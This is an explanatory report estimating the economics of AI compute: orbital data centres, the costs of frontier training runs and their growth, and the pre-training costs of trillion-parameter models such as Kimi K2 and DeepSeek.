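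Musk expects much lower costs. After the catch he wrote that propellant would fall below $500,000 a flight and that payload would exceed 200 tonnes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Changes Everything* (2026). Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, applied the rule of thumb that fuel is a quarter of a mature vehicle's operating cost, which gives $2 million a flight, or $10/kg. Musk had already suggested about $10/kg in May 2020. Forethought estimates a similar floor of $10–13/kg for propellant and ground operations, so Musk's figure is plausible as an eventual minimum, though it gives little indication of when SpaceX might reach it.

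These are all SpaceX's own costs, but other companies would pay SpaceX's price. With a 75% margin, a cost of $93/kg becomes a price of about $370/kg. Orbital computing could become economical for SpaceX years before it does for Google or Starcloud, unless competition brings the margin down. In May 2026, Google was negotiating a launch deal with SpaceX and also talking to other rocket companies, according to To Vima's *SpaceX and Google are in talks to launch data centers in orbit*.

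### What the comparisons include

The published comparisons reach different conclusions largely because they count different things.

| Study | Mass per kilowatt | Launch price | Making the satellite | Failed chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Berkel | 10 kg | $200/kg | Left out | Left out | Launch costs little beside a site on Earth |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | 21 kg | $200/kg | Left out | Left out | Launch costs about as much as electricity on Earth |
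| Forethought, middle scenario | Roughly 40 kg, inferred below | $100/kg | Included | 9% a year | About equal |
| Turyshev | 40 kg | $250–1,000/kg for launch and satellite together | Included | Left for a later step | Today's launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times too high |

Google's calculation uses a Starlink V2 Mini, with a mass of 575 kg, an estimated 28 kW of solar power and a five-year life:

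**575 kg × $200/kg ÷ (28 kW × 5 years) ≈ $820 per kilowatt per year**

The published launch cost is $810 per kilowatt per year at $200/kg, and $14,700 at today's $3,600/kg. Electricity for an American data centre costs $570–3,000 per kilowatt per year, so at $200/kg the launch would cost about as much as the power it replaces. If the satellite weighed 40 kg/kW, the launch cost at that price would roughly double to $1,600. The comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite itself, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say it is not a full economic analysis.

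Turyshev includes the cost of building the satellite as well as launching it. He takes the cost of infrastructure on Earth, without chips, as $10,000–40,000 per kilowatt and divides it by 40 kg per kilowatt. That leaves $250–1,000 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite, which must also cover ground links, operations, idle time and failures. The five-year budget of $11–17 billion gives a tighter limit of about $275–425 per kilogram, near the bottom of his range, largely because it counts only a quarter of the cost of a data center building on the ground that lasts 20 years.

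If launch costs $200 per kilogram, that limit leaves $75–225 per kilogram for making everything except the chips. A family car costs very roughly $25 per kilogram and an airliner more than $1,000. Satellite makers would have to keep their costs per kilogram much closer to a car's than an airliner's, even though the solar arrays, pumps and radiators must run for years without repair. SpaceX has the most experience mass-producing satellites, but it has not published a price for AI1.

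Forethought has the most complete comparison. Its totals cover one gigawatt for five years, including $25.6 billion of computing hardware:

| Scenario | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own solar power and batteries | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion |
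| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion |

The orbital scenarios also assume lighter satellites as launches get cheaper, so launch prices explain only part of the fall in cost. At a launch price of $100/kg, the orbital site costs 5% less than the cheapest site on the ground, a gap much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. Forethought also estimates that solar power in orbit becomes cheaper than off-grid solar power on the ground at about $250/kg. The whole site needs a lower launch price to compete because rockets must also carry the computers, radiators and structure.

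The middle scenario looks optimistic about manufacturing. It has $9.4 billion left after paying for chips. Forethought equates 1,095 launches with 4 GW, or about 41 kg/kW at 150 tonnes a launch. If the satellites in the middle scenario weigh about the same, launching them takes around $4 billion and leaves about $5.4 billion to build them, or about $135 per kilogram. Lighter satellites would leave more for each kilogram. Forethought notes that no production line exists for this kind of hardware.

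Another of Forethought's assumptions makes orbit look too expensive. At Meta, about 9% of the chips in a large training cluster failed per year. At that rate, a satellite that nobody can repair loses 38% of its computing capacity by the end of the fifth year, and Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launches and satellite hardware. But most of the lost chips work for part of the mission. Turyshev's formula, which averages over the five years, gives a penalty of about 25%. Using that figure would cut the cost of the middle scenario by nearly $1 billion.

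The cost also depends on how long a satellite lasts and how much of the time it runs. Lasting three years instead of five would raise its cost per year of service by two-thirds, and running only half the time would double the cost of each calculation. Google's prototype can run its AI model for only 15 minutes at a time because of heat, according to WXXI News' *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026). With such limits, a kilowatt of installed chips may not deliver a kilowatt's worth of computing, though a small test satellite with little radiator area is a poor guide to a commercial design.

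### How much avoiding delay is worth

Computing in orbit could be worth a higher price if it could be deployed faster than computing on the ground. Starcloud head Philip Johnston predicted in April 2026 that within six months companies would be "leaving chips in warehouses" for lack of power, according to Michigan Public (2026). Seven months later, some data centers are short of chips instead.

If $25.6 billion of computing hardware has a useful life of five years, each year it sits in storage wastes about $5 billion, before counting lost revenue. At 40 kg/kW, avoiding a one-year wait would justify paying about $130 more per kilogram of satellite. That is more than a launch price of $100 per kilogram, but small compared with today's launch prices.

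But a company that cannot get a grid connection has cheaper options than orbit. Forethought's site with its own solar and gas plant costs slightly less than the grid-connected one, and the one with solar panels and batteries costs $4.9 billion more over five years. Musk's xAI brought its first site in Memphis into service in 122 days with gas turbines on site. Paying more for orbit makes sense mainly where turbine shortages, permits or local votes block these options too. Chips also lose value while they wait for a launch, just as they do in a warehouse.

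Musk forecast that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years, which means by 2028 or early 2029. But SpaceX told investors to expect the first satellites no earlier than 2028 and warned them that orbital data centres might never be commercially viable. Lawyers write such warnings to cover every risk, so this one doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to fail. Musk also had a financial interest in his forecast. To Vima reports that orbital computing was at the centre of SpaceX's pitch to investors, and the Payne Institute's *SpaceX’s targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn’t happened yet* (2026) links the company's valuation to routine Starship flights and working orbital data centres.

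Forethought expects orbit to become competitive between 2029 and 2031 if Starship's development stays on schedule. It doubts that orbital sites will hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030. Google is designing for the 2030s, and Terzi and Nicoli forecast that launches in 2040 will still cost three times Forethought's break-even price. To meet Musk's date, SpaceX would need to fly each Starship about ten times and build satellites for at most a few hundred dollars per kilogram, both within about two years.

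## How much does a frontier training run cost?

A data centre lasts for years but a training run takes only months, so the cost of a run depends on how much of the spending on hardware, buildings and staff is counted towards it. Estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, range from $40 million to $800 million because they measure different things. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a much larger run, for xAI's Grok 4, cost about $490 million. Developers have not published costs for the leading closed models of 2026, but company accounts suggest that the largest runs now cost around a billion dollars.

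### Four prices for GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised price, which covers only the value the hardware loses during the final run, plus electricity. They assume chips lose value because newer ones do more work per dollar, so a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year. On this basis, GPT-4's final run cost $40 million.

A rough reconstruction shows where that number comes from. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that GPT-4 trained on about 25,000 of NVIDIA's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The other inputs, apart from the electricity price and the power of a server, come from Cottier and colleagues:

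- An A100 cost $15,000 when new. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network between servers gives about $30,600 per chip.
- Training began roughly 1.75 years after the A100 became available. By then the value had fallen to $30,600 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.75), or about $17,400.
- Running 25,000 chips for 95 days uses about 6,500 chip-years, and the chips lose value at 32% a year.

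**6,500 chip-years × $17,400 × 0.32 per year ≈ $36 million**

Electricity adds about $3 million. The total is about 5% of the cluster's purchase price, because the chips had lost 43% of their value before the run began and lost only 8% of the remainder during it. The method counts only the value lost during the run, so it assumes that the owner has other work for the chips before and after, when someone still bears the loss in value even if they sit idle.

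The second method multiplies the same chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, produced with Epoch AI, used this method to estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, or about $1.37 per chip-hour. Rent also covers the provider's buildings, staff and profit. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud estimates were about twice the amortised ones on average, and they consider the cloud estimates too high for large developers, who own their chips or negotiate discounts.

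Buying the whole cluster would have cost about $800 million. This is the right figure for a company that has no chips and cannot rent enough, but it overstates the cost of the run itself because the chips could be reused afterward.

The fourth price covers all of a model's development, including experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development takes about 2.2 times as much computation as the final run. Their evidence includes BLOOM, an open model whose developers used about 63% of their computation on smaller versions, and Meta's OPT-175B, whose developers estimated that they used roughly twice as much computation in total as in the largest run. Applying the 2.2 ratio to GPT-4 gives an amortised hardware cost of $90 million. Hardware made up 47 to 64% of the full development cost of the four models they examined, so GPT-4's total was very roughly $140–190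 million. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which fits this total better than the cost of the final run.

| Way of counting | GPT-4 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware and energy | $40 million | Buildings, staff, experiments |
| Cloud rental | $78 million | Staff, experiments |
| Full development, amortised | Roughly $140–190 million | Buildings, training data |
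| Purchase of the cluster | $800 million | Energy, staff, buildings |

All four figures are estimates with wide margins of error. For models trained on NVIDIA-type chips, Cottier and colleagues expect the true amortised cost to be between 0.3 and 4 times their figure, which for GPT-4 means $12–160 million. They could compare their methods with reported spending for only two models. The OPT-175B logbook implies a bill of $1.98 million, against a cloud estimate of $1.5 million and an amortised estimate of $0.7 million. For BLOOM, the final run's share of the budget was about $1.2 million, between an amortised estimate of $0.8–0.9 million and a cloud estimate of $2 million. Two small models are not conclusive evidence, but they suggest that the amortised method underestimates what developers pay when they rent hardware.

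The gap between amortised and rental cost is widest for Google, which designs its own chips. Cottier and colleagues estimated that Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023, cost $30 million to train, assuming a TPU costs Google about $5,000. The AI Index used cloud rates and estimated $191 million for the same run. Comparing one developer's amortised cost with another's rental cost can therefore make the more expensive run look cheaper.

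### The trend and its billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues applied the amortised method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the top ten for training computation when it was released. Costs rose 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Using cloud prices instead gave almost the same rate, 2.5-fold, so the growth rate is more reliable than the cost estimate for any single model.

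On average, AI chips made up 44% of the amortised cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Staff account for 29 to 49% of the cost of the whole development if their equity is included, or 19 to 33% if it is not. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4.

From GPT-4's $40 million, the trend reaches a billion dollars around the start of 2027:

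**$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion**

Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost more than the roughly $310 million that the trend predicted for that month. The highest publicly known cost has barely risen since then. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026, that record was only about ten times GPT-4's cost after adjusting for inflation, while the trend predicted about 18 times.

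Missing data are at least as likely an explanation as a slowdown in growth. Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models, and the developers of closed models publish little that would help outsiders estimate their costs. No well-founded public estimate appears to exist for the leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Developers of open models disclose more, and some of those models have over a trillion parameters, but the cost of training them is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic spends.

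### What company accounts reveal

Companies keep the cost of individual training runs secret, but their accounts can show total spending on computing, which limits what any one run could have cost. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5.

MiniMax and Z.ai published their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Neither gave a price for each model, so Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP of the released models and converted them into rent:

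**cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

At an assumed price of $1.50 per chip-hour and 35% utilization, a pre-training run of 10^25 FLOP on H800 chips would cost $12 million. At an assumed $3.00 and 15% utilization, it would cost $56 million. The cost is uncertain by a factor of nearly five even when the FLOP count is known exactly.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs, share | Final runs, cost |
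|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | About $500 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | About $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | About $27 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's true share is probably below 12.3% because its reported spending excludes the hardware it owns.

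Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier can skip experiments and put more of their money into final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, which is one way to avoid doing the research. Z.ai does not fit, because the share it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to decide the question. There is much stronger evidence that most R&D money goes to things other than final runs, since this holds for all three companies despite a large difference in size.

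Anthropic's prospectus, which became public in the autumn of 2026, covers far larger sums. The table's figures come from Tom's Hardware's article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The first two rows are from Anthropic's accounts, and the last two are estimates by Tom's Hardware.

| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All workloads | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
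| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic manages its chips as one pool for all this work, and these figures do not separate training from research or one model from another. If its final runs took the same share of R&D compute as those of the other three companies, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That range covers several models, and the $5.93 billion also includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude. On these figures, a single run could have cost a billion dollars, but several hundred million is more likely.

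Anthropic's spending then jumped to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, more than in the whole first half, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026). It had been $433 million in all of 2023 and, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, $7.33 billion in 2025. Part of the latest rise probably came from higher prices rather than more computation. Temporary discounts from SpaceX, one of Anthropic's suppliers, had probably expired, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*.

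You's estimate of OpenAI's growth is threefold a year. OpenAI started from a higher level. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Both companies' totals cover more than training. Anthropic's, for example, also includes research and inference for customers and free users. The two companies also count differently when a cloud partner such as Amazon or Microsoft sells access to their models. Anthropic pays for that computing and records all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic's totals for those years therefore include inference sold through cloud partners, which OpenAI's leave out.

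### Amodei's forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the best-known forecasts of training costs. In an April 2024 interview cited by Cottier and colleagues, he expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. A few months later, on the podcast *In Good Company*, he said that runs costing $10 billion or even $100 billion could come in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

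If these forecasts meant the cost of the resources a run uses, they were too high. OpenAI's final training runs for 2024 cost about half a billion dollars in total, and Grok 4 cost about the same a year later. Amodei himself wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Google has published too little to rule out that it did a billion-dollar run earlier.

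The $10 billion forecast for 2026 also looks wrong. If OpenAI puts two-thirds of its $50 billion into R&D, about the share Tom's Hardware estimates for Anthropic, and 10 to 23% of that into final runs, it would spend $3.2–7.5 billion on the final runs of all its models combined. If spending tripled again in 2027 and the shares stayed the same, that total would be $10–23 billion, so a single $100 billion run by then is close to impossible.

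Amodei's forecasts are much more accurate if read as prices for the clusters used in training runs. GPT-4's cluster would already have cost $800 million in 2022. A one-gigawatt AI data centre now costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, $10 billion buys a site of about 260 megawatts, the New Carlisle campus would cost about $39 billion, and Fairwater would cost $86 billion at the size Epoch AI expects for 2028. But Amodei spoke of training runs rather than buildings, and Cottier and colleagues took him to mean amortised cost, so this reading makes his numbers look accurate but does less to show that his forecasts were right.

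Their own forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2027 is holding up better. Going by the Anthropic figures, such a run is within reach, though no developer has confirmed one.

### How far runs could grow

Cottier and colleagues found that the power needed for a frontier training run grew 2.2-fold a year. Gemini Ultra's run drew an estimated 35 megawatts at the end of 2023. At that growth rate, a run would need one gigawatt in 2028 and nearly five in 2030. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body funded largely by utilities, projected in 2025 that the largest runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. One-gigawatt sites already exist, so the largest sites can currently supply more power than the trend requires. If Fairwater remains the largest site, the trend would exceed its capacity in about 2029. Developers would then need a bigger campus or a way to train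 across several.

In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the tightest constraints. By van Berkel's figures, a gigawatt site performs 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Such a run would therefore need 14 gigawatts for 100 days, or a little over 5 gigawatts for nine months.

Its cost follows from Forethought's estimate of $37.6 billion for a gigawatt over five years, or $7.5 billion a year:

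**5.2 GW × 0.75 years × $7.5 billion per GW-year ≈ $29 billion**

If chips keep getting cheaper at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, the same run would cost about $11 billion at the start of 2030. Their cost trend reaches $15 billion by then, so Epoch AI's projection doesn't require costs to grow faster than they have in the past. However, van Berkel's chip speeds are optimistic. With 16-bit numbers, the run would need nearly three times as much hardware and money.

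**Run length.** A longer run gets more out of the same chips, but a company with a fixed release date has to start it earlier, on older chips and with older methods. If the useful work from each dollar of computing grows at a continuous rate g per year, waiting stops paying when the run is 1 ÷ g years long. For chips alone, g is about 0.32, which gives three years. Training methods improve much faster. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given result falls to roughly a third each year, which adds about 1.1 to g:

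**best length = 1 ÷ (0.32 + 1.1) ≈ 0.7 years, or between eight and nine months**

This is close to Epoch AI's limit of about nine months. Runs had been getting about 20% longer each year. Going from GPT-4's 95 days to nine months would multiply the computation by less than three, and further growth would have to come from more or better chips.

**Data.** Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a dense model makes the best use of its training computation at about 20 tokens per parameter. With N parameters and 20N tokens, the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter and token gives:

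**6 × N × 20N = 2 × 10^29, so N ≈ 41 trillion**

Such a model would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI has estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at around 300 trillion, though the estimate is very uncertain. Developers can repeat text a few times with little loss of quality, add images and video, or have models write synthetic data. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computation without needing new human text. A shortage of text therefore seems more likely to change the mix of training than to prevent it, though nobody has shown that these substitutes work as well at 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

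Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Digitec, so it could pay for a $10 billion run several times over. Lenders have also financed its American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* (August 2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of this debt, much of it arranged before the company's revenue rose sharply. But Anthropic also has $895 billion of obligations and planned investments, $70 billion of it due within a year.

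A training run can also use computing that would otherwise serve paying customers, and the lost sales don't appear in any account of its cost. Anthropic told investors that customers want more computing than it can supply, and Tom's Hardware's figures imply that it earns $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spends on serving them. If demand held up at the same prices, Anthropic would lose $3.4 billion in sales by moving $500 million of computing from customers to a training run. It would still have to train new models to keep those customers, but a large run has to be worth more to the company than the rental bill.

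The supply of chips is a slower limit on the growth of training runs. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the cost of a frontier run grows 2.4-fold a year and chips improve by 38% a year, the run's computation grows about 3.3-fold a year. Its share of the new supply would then double roughly every two and a half years.

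There is room for that at first, because most AI computing probably goes to uses other than frontier development, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. Making the total supply grow faster would be much harder. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Most of them already invest more than their operations bring in, so another doubling or two would depend on outside lenders and on AI revenue growing nearly as fast as the spending.

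## What does it cost to train a trillion-parameter model?

The final training run of a trillion-parameter model can cost about $4 million or about $170 million on the same chips at the same hourly price, depending on how many parameters are active and how many tokens the model is trained on. Total size also adds costs, mainly for memory and communication, that the usual FLOP count leaves out.

### One size, two prices

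Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is at the cheap end. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32.6 billion for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report. Suppose each chip achieves 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s and costs $2 per hour. By the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter and token:

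**6 × 32.6 × 10^9 × 15.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP**

**3.0 × 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 2.1 million chip-hours ≈ $4.2 million**

Now take a hypothetical dense model with 1 trillion parameters. At the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, it would train on 20 trillion tokens:

**6 × 10^12 × 20 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP ≈ 83 million chip-hours ≈ $167 million**

The dense model needs 40 times as much computation as Kimi K2 because it uses 31 times as many parameters per token and trains on 1.3 times as many tokens. A cluster of 2,048 chips would finish the Kimi K2 run in 43 days and the dense run in more than four and a half years.

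At these prices, 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, and $1 billion buys about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $690 million at the same prices. Epoch AI's own estimate of the cost was $490 million, so $2 an hour may be too high for a company that buys chips in bulk.

### How the price and the speed change the result

Moonshot used NVIDIA's H800 chips, which peak at 989 teraFLOP/s for dense 16-bit work. The Kimi Team did not use 8-bit arithmetic, so 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s is about 40% utilization, above the 15 to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training. The table shows each cost at lower speeds and other prices.

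| Speed achieved per chip | Price per chip-hour | Kimi K2 | Dense model | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s | $1.50 | $3.2 million | $125 million | $104 million |
| 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s | $2.00 | $4.2 million | $167 million | $139 million |
| 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s | $3.00 | $6.3 million | $250 million | $208 million |
| 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s | $2.00 | $6.7 million | $267 million | $222 million |
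| 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s | $2.00 | $11 million | $444 million | $370 million |
| 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s | $3.00 | $17 million | $667 million | $556 million |

The cost estimates for each model vary by a factor of about five, but the highest for Kimi K2 is still far below the lowest for the dense model. The real gap is probably a little narrower than 40-fold, because training a mixture-of-experts model involves more time moving data between chips. If Kimi K2 ran at 2.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s and the dense model at 4 × 10^14, the dense run would cost 25 times as much.

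Smaller corrections barely change the Kimi K2 figure. Attention adds about 5% at a context of 4,096 tokens, by Kaplan and colleagues' formula. The Kimi Team also describes final stages of 400 billion and 60 billion tokens, which would add 3% if the 15.5 trillion tokens do not already include them.

Newer chips affect the cost more. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the cost of an NVIDIA B300 at $2.26 an hour in July 2026, for a large cloud company that owns it. If the B300 has the same 16-bit speed as the chips in van Berkel's rack, about 2.5 times the H800's, then 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization costs about $63 million. The hourly price is higher than in the Kimi K2 calculation, but each FLOP costs less than half as much.

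### What the $5.6 million and $4.6 million figures cover

The best-known low training cost comes from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open models. Its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024, lists the time that the final training took on H800 chips:

- 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training
- 119,000 chip-hours to extend the context
- 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant

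DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million hours, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. The hours come from the company's own records, but the rent is hypothetical because DeepSeek owned the chips. DeepSeek says the sum excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. The sum also excludes staff and the purchase of the cluster. The 2,048 chips would have cost about $100 million, assuming $25,000 per chip and Cottier and colleagues' mark-ups for servers and networks.

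Within those limits, the claim is credible. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing that by the pre-training hours gives 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, an ordinary speed for this hardware. Kimi K2 has 55% more parameters than DeepSeek-V3 but took about 8% less computation to train, because it uses fewer of them for each token. At DeepSeek's speed, the Kimi K2 run would take about 2.5 million chip-hours and cost $4.9 million.

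In November 2025 a similar number circulated for Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of Kimi K2 trained further to reason at length. CNBC, as quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, attributed a cost of $4.6 million to one unnamed source. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied in a public question-and-answer session that this "is not an official number". He said the cost was hard to quantify because a major part of it was research and experiments, according to Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*. Zhang (2025) words his answer differently and includes a mention of failed experiments.

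The press figure of $4.6 million lies between the $4.2 million and $4.9 million calculated above for the original Kimi K2, so it very probably describes the base model's final run. It might also include the extra training for reasoning, which can be cheap. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 at $294,000, again assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding the cost of V3 itself. Reports differ on which model the $4.6 million was for. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* attributes it to "the Kimi K2 model".

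Yang's objection is fair. If final training runs took the same share of R&D compute spending at Moonshot as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied (10 to 23%), the computing behind Kimi K2 cost $19–44 million, which still excludes staff costs.

Although these figures are far below the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spend, Chinese developers may pay more per FLOP. DeepSeek's figure works out to about $170 million per 10^26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply about $100 million. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but Grok 4 cost so much more in total mainly because it used about 150 times as much computation, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot got strong performance from small runs. Commentators often conclude from the totals that Chinese developers train far more cheaply, and KMJournal quotes a Moonshot representative making roughly that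 claim.

### From Switch Transformer to Behemoth

Developers passed a trillion parameters before ChatGPT existed. In January 2021, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer at Google described the Switch Transformer, whose largest version had 1.6 trillion parameters. Its router sent each token to only one of 2,048 experts, so processing a passage took about a seventh of the computation that Google's dense 11-billion-parameter T5 model needed.

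That year NVIDIA also ran training steps of a dense trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100 chips, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. This showed that engineers could split such a model across chips and keep the chips busy, but NVIDIA did not finish training it. The company estimated that training on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days. At that pace, 20 trillion tokens would take about ten years.

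OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. SemiAnalysis reported in 2023 that it had about 1.8 trillion parameters, used about 280 billion of them per token and trained on 13 trillion tokens. The last two figures imply 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The same report says training took 90 to 100 days on 25,000 chips, so the chips would have run at about a third of their peak throughput, which is plausible. But these figures all come from one source, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

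Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, with nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta reported training it with 8-bit numbers on 32,000 chips, at 390 teraFLOP/s per chip. It also said the training data for the Llama 4 models contained more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion, the run took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and would cost $72 million at $2 per chip-hour. Meta never released the model, so the price of released models doesn't include the cost of this run.

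### The trillion-parameter models of 2026

Most of the trillion-parameter models with published sizes are now Chinese and open. The parameter and token counts in the table come from the developers, except for GPT-4's. The FLOP and cost figures are estimates for pre-training, and the costs assume 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip and $2 per chip-hour. A dash means there is no reliable public figure.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Cost |
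|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023, unconfirmed) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 13 trillion | 2.2 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025, unreleased) | Nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | About 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 | $72 million |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | $4.2 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 + 15 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | $8.3 million |
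| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | $13 million |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026, preview) | 2.4 trillion | – | – | – | – |

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports the figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model's total size is close to what SemiAnalysis reported for GPT-4, but by these estimates its training needed less than half the computation, despite using two and a half times as many tokens.

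A token count can understate the computation used to train a model. AgentWiki's *Moonshot Kimi K2*, citing an NVIDIA model card, gives 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images for Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot built K2.5 by continuing to train Kimi K2, so the total computation also includes the earlier run.

Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens Kimi K3 trained on, how many chips it used or for how long, according to Wallstreetcn. The model's size is better established. Rots (2026) independently reconstructed the design in code in *Kimi K3* and counted 2.778 trillion parameters, of which 104.1 billion are active. Each trillion training tokens would take 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $870,000. With as many tokens as DeepSeek V4 Pro, pre-training would take 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $29 million. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take 160 trillion tokens, so Kimi K3, the largest open model of 2026,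 almost certainly cost far less to pre-train than a dense model a third its size would.

Moonshot also says in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that changes to the design and the data made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2. If so, Kimi K2's methods would have needed about 2.5 times the computation to match what Kimi K3 learned, and two runs with equal FLOP counts can produce models of quite different quality.

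Total size is an unreliable guide to quality too. DeepSeek's later model V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, about a third of V4 Pro's total, and uses 8 or 16 billion per token, compared with V4 Pro's 49 billion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that, before post-training, the model performed about as well as V4 Pro in DeepSeek's internal tests, and attributes this partly to better training data.

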